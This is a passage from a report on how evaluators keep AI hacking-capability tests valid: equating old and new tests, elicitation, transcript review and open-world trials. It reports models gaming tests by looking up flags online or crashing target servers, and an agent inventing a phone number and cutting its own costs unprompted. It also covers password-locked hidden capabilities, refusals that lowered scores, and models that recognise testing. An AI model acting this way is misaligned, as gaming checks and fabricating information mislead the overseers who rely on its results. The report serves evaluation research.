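If the model now solves 10 of the 20, it would probably solve about 35 of the 70, for a total of 65%, which would cast serious doubt on the claim. If it solves none, the total is unlikely to be above 38%, because if nine or more of the 70 were now solvable, a sample of 20 would include none of them less than 4% of the time. This assumes that the model can still solve the original 30 tasks. A result of zero applies only to this scaffold, and a better one might appear a month later.

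### Bridging studies and test equating

Exam boards regularly replace their questions, and a new exam may be harder than the old one. To compare results, they use equating, which requires the two exams to share something. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes two common choices, shared questions and shared test-takers. Shared test-takers work especially well for AI because a language model can attempt every question in a large collection, which people can rarely do.

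In an invented example, three models take both versions of a hacking test:

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 10% |
| B | 40% | 25% |
| C | 60% | 40% |

These scores lie on a straight line:

new score = 0.75 × old score − 5.

A limit of 50% on the old test therefore corresponds to 32.5% on the new one. If a fourth model scores 36% on the new test, equivalent to about 55% on the old one, it is over the limit. A company that changed the tasks but kept the 50% limit would have treated the model as safe.

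The conversion works only within the range of the shared models' scores. A score of 75% on the new test would convert to 107% on the old one, which is impossible. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) addresses this by keeping a fixed set of calibrated tasks and generating harder ones when a new model is outside their range. The new tasks go on the same difficulty scale, so old and new results remain comparable.

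If the developer has withdrawn the old models, evaluators have to rely on the tasks that the old and new tests share. Suppose a withdrawn model scored 40% on the old test and solved 12 of the 30 shared tasks, also 40%. A new model scores 50% on the new test and solves 18 of the shared tasks, or 60%. Comparing the overall scores gives a gain of 10 points, but comparing results on the shared tasks gives 20, because the other tasks in the new test are harder. The new model would probably have scored about 60% on the old test, though with only 30 shared tasks, that estimate has a standard error of about 9 points.

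Shared tasks can also change in difficulty. If answers to three of them leaked and the new model solved those three from memory, its real gain would be 10 points after all. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) uses a method that could help find such tasks. It compares translated versions of benchmarks, uses as anchors the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varies least between languages, and looks for other questions that have become unexpectedly easy or hard. Evaluators could do the same with two versions of a hacking test. But if most of the answers leaked, the anchor questions would become easier too, and the leak would look like a rise in skill.

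Some uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. Using data from 22 language models on three benchmarks, NIST tried statistical methods that estimate each question's difficulty along with the models' accuracy. This kind of analysis can show how much of the variation in scores comes from the questions.

Even a perfect bridge between two versions of a test shows only that they agree. For example, METR's comparison of its old and new software could show whether the switch had changed the time horizons, but not whether either system elicited the models' full capabilities.

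### New elicitation and held-out tasks

When better elicitation methods become available, evaluators need to try again to elicit the model's best performance, because past attempts have often fallen short. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have discovered hidden capabilities in models, sometimes long after release. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

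If evaluators adjust a scaffold until it does well on particular tasks, some of the gain may be specific to those tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore recommends dividing the tasks into three groups. Evaluators study the model's behavior on a handful of tasks, use 70–80% of the tasks to improve their prompts and settings, and keep the remaining 20–30% for the final score. They should not look at the final group until they have finished making changes.

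The split makes the final score less precise. With 100 tasks, the final group might contain 24, so a score of 50% would have a standard error of about 10 points, which is too imprecise for a model near a threshold. The percentages are only a rule of thumb, and adding tasks would help more than changing the split.

Held-out tasks measure how well a scaffold works on new problems, but an attacker may care about only one target and adapt everything to it. Evaluators should therefore also report successes from the tuning stage, unless the prompts gave away the answers, because those successes show what a determined user could achieve on a particular task.

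Outsiders can also keep the tasks hidden from the developer. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they have not seen. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, it will begin with models that process images and text. The programme is an example of how to limit leaks, but it does not yet provide results on dangerous capabilities.

AISI's protocol adds several precautions from experimental science. Researchers set a baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a small pilot and keep information from leaking between tuning and testing. They also report methods that failed, which helps later teams revalidate a test because a method that failed on one model may work on the next.

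AISI also considers how attackers differ in their skill with models, knowledge of the subject and access to computing power. A new scaffold may matter a great deal for a state that can run it a thousand times and very little for someone with a laptop, so one elicitation result may not settle the claim for both.

None of this shows that elicitation is complete, but *The Elicitation Game* offers a partial check. It trained models to hide a capability unless the prompt contained a password, then tested whether common elicitation methods could reveal it. If a method fails to reveal a capability that researchers know is there, its failure on an ordinary model is little evidence that the capability is absent. Success is less informative, because a deliberately locked capability may be easier to find than one that needs a scaffold nobody has invented.

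### Reading transcripts

A transcript records what a model received, wrote and did during an attempt. Reading even a few can show that evaluators have misinterpreted a score, and it often takes much less effort than running the test again.

Some scores turn out to be too low. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that faulty and ambiguous tasks had caused a test of airline customer service agents to understate performance by nearly 50%, measured by how often an agent succeeded in all five of its attempts at a task. They also cite a scoring bug in one of METR's task sets that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%.

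Transcripts can also reveal undeserved successes. NIST searched its transcripts for cheating and found that models had looked up flags or walkthroughs online in at least 0.3% of attempts on Cybench. On an internal test of known software flaws, they had passed at least 4.8% of attempts by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. Cheating at these rates would barely change a Cybench score, but it could add about 5 points on the internal test, enough to lift a model above a limit it would otherwise fall below.

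Nobody can read everything, so evaluators have to choose. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, a guide by researchers from AISI, the US government's AI testing centre, METR and elsewhere, suggest looking at:

- attempts that ran into a token limit or tool error;
- successes that took suspiciously few steps;
- tasks on which repeated attempts gave different results;
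- cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones.

In one example from Cybench, a model with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per attempt did worse than expected, and its transcripts showed it declining key steps as too dangerous or giving up halfway. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found only some of these refusals, because models phrase them in many ways. An AI system can search more flexibly, but people still need to check a sample of its judgements.

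In this example, a low score partly measured the model's willingness to help. Repeating the test with a helpful-only version of the model addresses this. But transcripts cannot show how well the model would have done with a different scaffold, and the model may have memorised a solution that looks clean. Results are also less certain for models that can recognise when they are being tested.

### Evidence from outside the test

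The checks so far mostly concern what happens during a test. To find out whether the tasks still resemble the threat, evaluators need evidence from a different method, such as expert assessments or records of how people use the model. Instead of relying on ExploitBench, OpenAI used evidence from experts who tried Astra on a hardened browser and operating system.

Evidence from real-world use is hard to interpret when nobody has reported an attack. The model may be unable to carry one out, attackers may not have tried, safeguards may have stopped them, or victims may not know that AI was involved. Expert assessments are more controlled, but they are slow and usually cover few cases.

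In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) propose a more systematic way to study difficult work. To find the upper limit of what an agent can do, evaluators give it one or a few long tasks, usually in a real setting. People can help with obstacles unrelated to the skill being tested, and evaluators study the transcript closely instead of relying on a score.

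For their first trial, after two practice runs, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Besides the coding, which was the easy part, the agent had to set up certificates, write and publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and follow the review. It had its own virtual computer, email address and developer account.

The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People intervened five times. Four interventions were due to Apple's rules or a software crash, and the fifth was avoidable because the agent had forgotten where it stored some credentials. The trial cost about $1,000, of which $25 was spent on building and submitting the app and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had finished its review.

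A pass-or-fail score would not have recorded some of the most useful findings. The agent invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one. It also found a way to cut its running costs from $35 an hour to $3 without being told to. Apple approved the finished app even though its sound switch did nothing, so the approval was not strong evidence of quality.

One success can refute a claim that a model cannot do something, so this kind of study is valuable when an old test gives low scores. But one success is weak evidence of reliability, because a model with only a 10% chance of finishing could still succeed in a single trial. Repeating the App Store trial 100 times would cost about $100,000 and add many test apps to Apple's review queue.

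The trial cannot be repeated exactly, because the internet changes, Apple can change its rules, and a later agent may find a published account of the first trial. Kapoor and colleagues accept these limits and do not recommend the method for ranking models. Because human help can make the result harder to interpret, they ask evaluators to record every intervention. They also recommend stating in advance what the trial measures, doing practice runs, monitoring the agent, publishing the transcripts and reporting the cost.

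Dangerous capabilities are harder to test in real-world conditions. Researchers can submit a harmless app to a real company, but they cannot attack a real hospital or make a real pathogen. They can instead use systems whose owners have agreed, or a harmless task that needs similar skills, but they then have to ask how closely the test resembles the threat.

### What current guidance asks evaluators to record

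In the United States, much of the guidance comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. By October 2026, it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name it uses in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces the center's main document on this subject, a voluntary draft from January 2026 that covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results.

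According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), NIST's draft describes automated benchmarks as most useful when tasks are structured, easy to verify and stable over time. Hacking tasks usually meet the first two conditions, but attackers' methods and targets keep changing. The draft also describes whether to allow internet access as an especially important choice, because a model with access can find the answers online.

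| Guidance | What evaluators should record |
|---|---|
| AISI's elicitation protocol | Experimental results in a consistent format, including methods that did not help |
| CAISI's draft on benchmarks | What the evaluators want to measure and how they will use the result; whether each benchmark measures it directly or serves as a proxy; the uncertainty in the score |
| The international network's guidance | The model version and provider; the exact code, prompts and settings; whether safeguards were on; any jailbreaks tried; settings tried and discarded; full transcripts |

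The provider matters because two companies can run the same model differently, for example with a shorter context or in a compressed form that saves computing power. The network suggests comparing a few early results with published scores to catch a model that is running badly. These records cover more than the VERSIO-AI checklist for academic papers, and a later team would need most of them to work out what has changed.

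The network's guidance does not cover how to interpret results, and it leaves agent tests and uplift trials mostly to other documents. It can help evaluators produce a well-documented score, but it does not help them decide whether an old score still supports a release. CAISI has begun to cover more types of test. On 24 November 2026 it published a draft on uplift trials, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and invited comments until 22 February. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the agency's current term for advanced AI.

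Outsiders can apply these methods only to tests they know about. In August, the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House did not disclose the document or the measures it would use, so outsiders cannot check whether those measures have become outdated.

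### Keeping a frozen test and an updated test

Evaluators can keep two versions of a test, a frozen one to compare models over time and an updated one to keep up with attackers. The frozen version has fixed tasks, software, scaffold and budget. For the updated version, evaluators use the best methods available and replace tasks that no longer work.

Suppose a company starts both tests in January with the same tasks and scaffold. By December, it has a better scaffold for the updated test and a new model. The scores are invented:

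| | Frozen test | Updated test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model in January | 30% | 30% |
| Old model in December | 30% | 62% |
| New model in December | 45% | 70% |

If the company's limit is 50%, both models score below it on the frozen test and above it on the updated test. The updated test is the relevant one for a decision about safeguards. The frozen test is still useful because it shows that the new model is better even with the old scaffold.

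The company also needs to retest the old model with the better scaffold. The scaffold alone raised the old model's score by 32 points, and switching to the new model added 8. Without the retest, the company would see only a rise from 30% to 70% on the updated test and might credit all 40 points to the new model. The split depends on which change comes first. If the company switches models before scaffolds, the new model adds 15 points and the better scaffold then adds 25.

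Running a frozen test alongside an updated one adds the cost of more computing power and of maintaining old software, but the frozen test can run automatically on a small budget. At the average of $10 per attempt that AISI reported for its larger budget, five attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $5,000. Most of the expense is likely to be the expert work of improving the updated test, which a company needs anyway to know what attackers could do. The company can retire the frozen test once the best models all reach its ceiling.

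A company that runs both a frozen test and an updated one can choose the more convenient result. It can prevent this by deciding beforehand that the updated test will determine its safeguards and that a high score on either test will lead to an investigation. Differences between the scores can also help locate a problem. If a new model does much better on the frozen test but no better on fresh tasks of similar difficulty, evaluators should look for leaked answers. If an unchanged model's score falls after an update, the new tasks may be harder or the new software may be faulty.

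The updated test is easier to manipulate, because a company could keep scores below the limit by adding harder tasks. Retesting old models after every update guards against this, because their scores would also fall and the company would have to lower the limit to match. An outside evaluator can check that adjustment only if the company shares the old models' results and keeps those models available.
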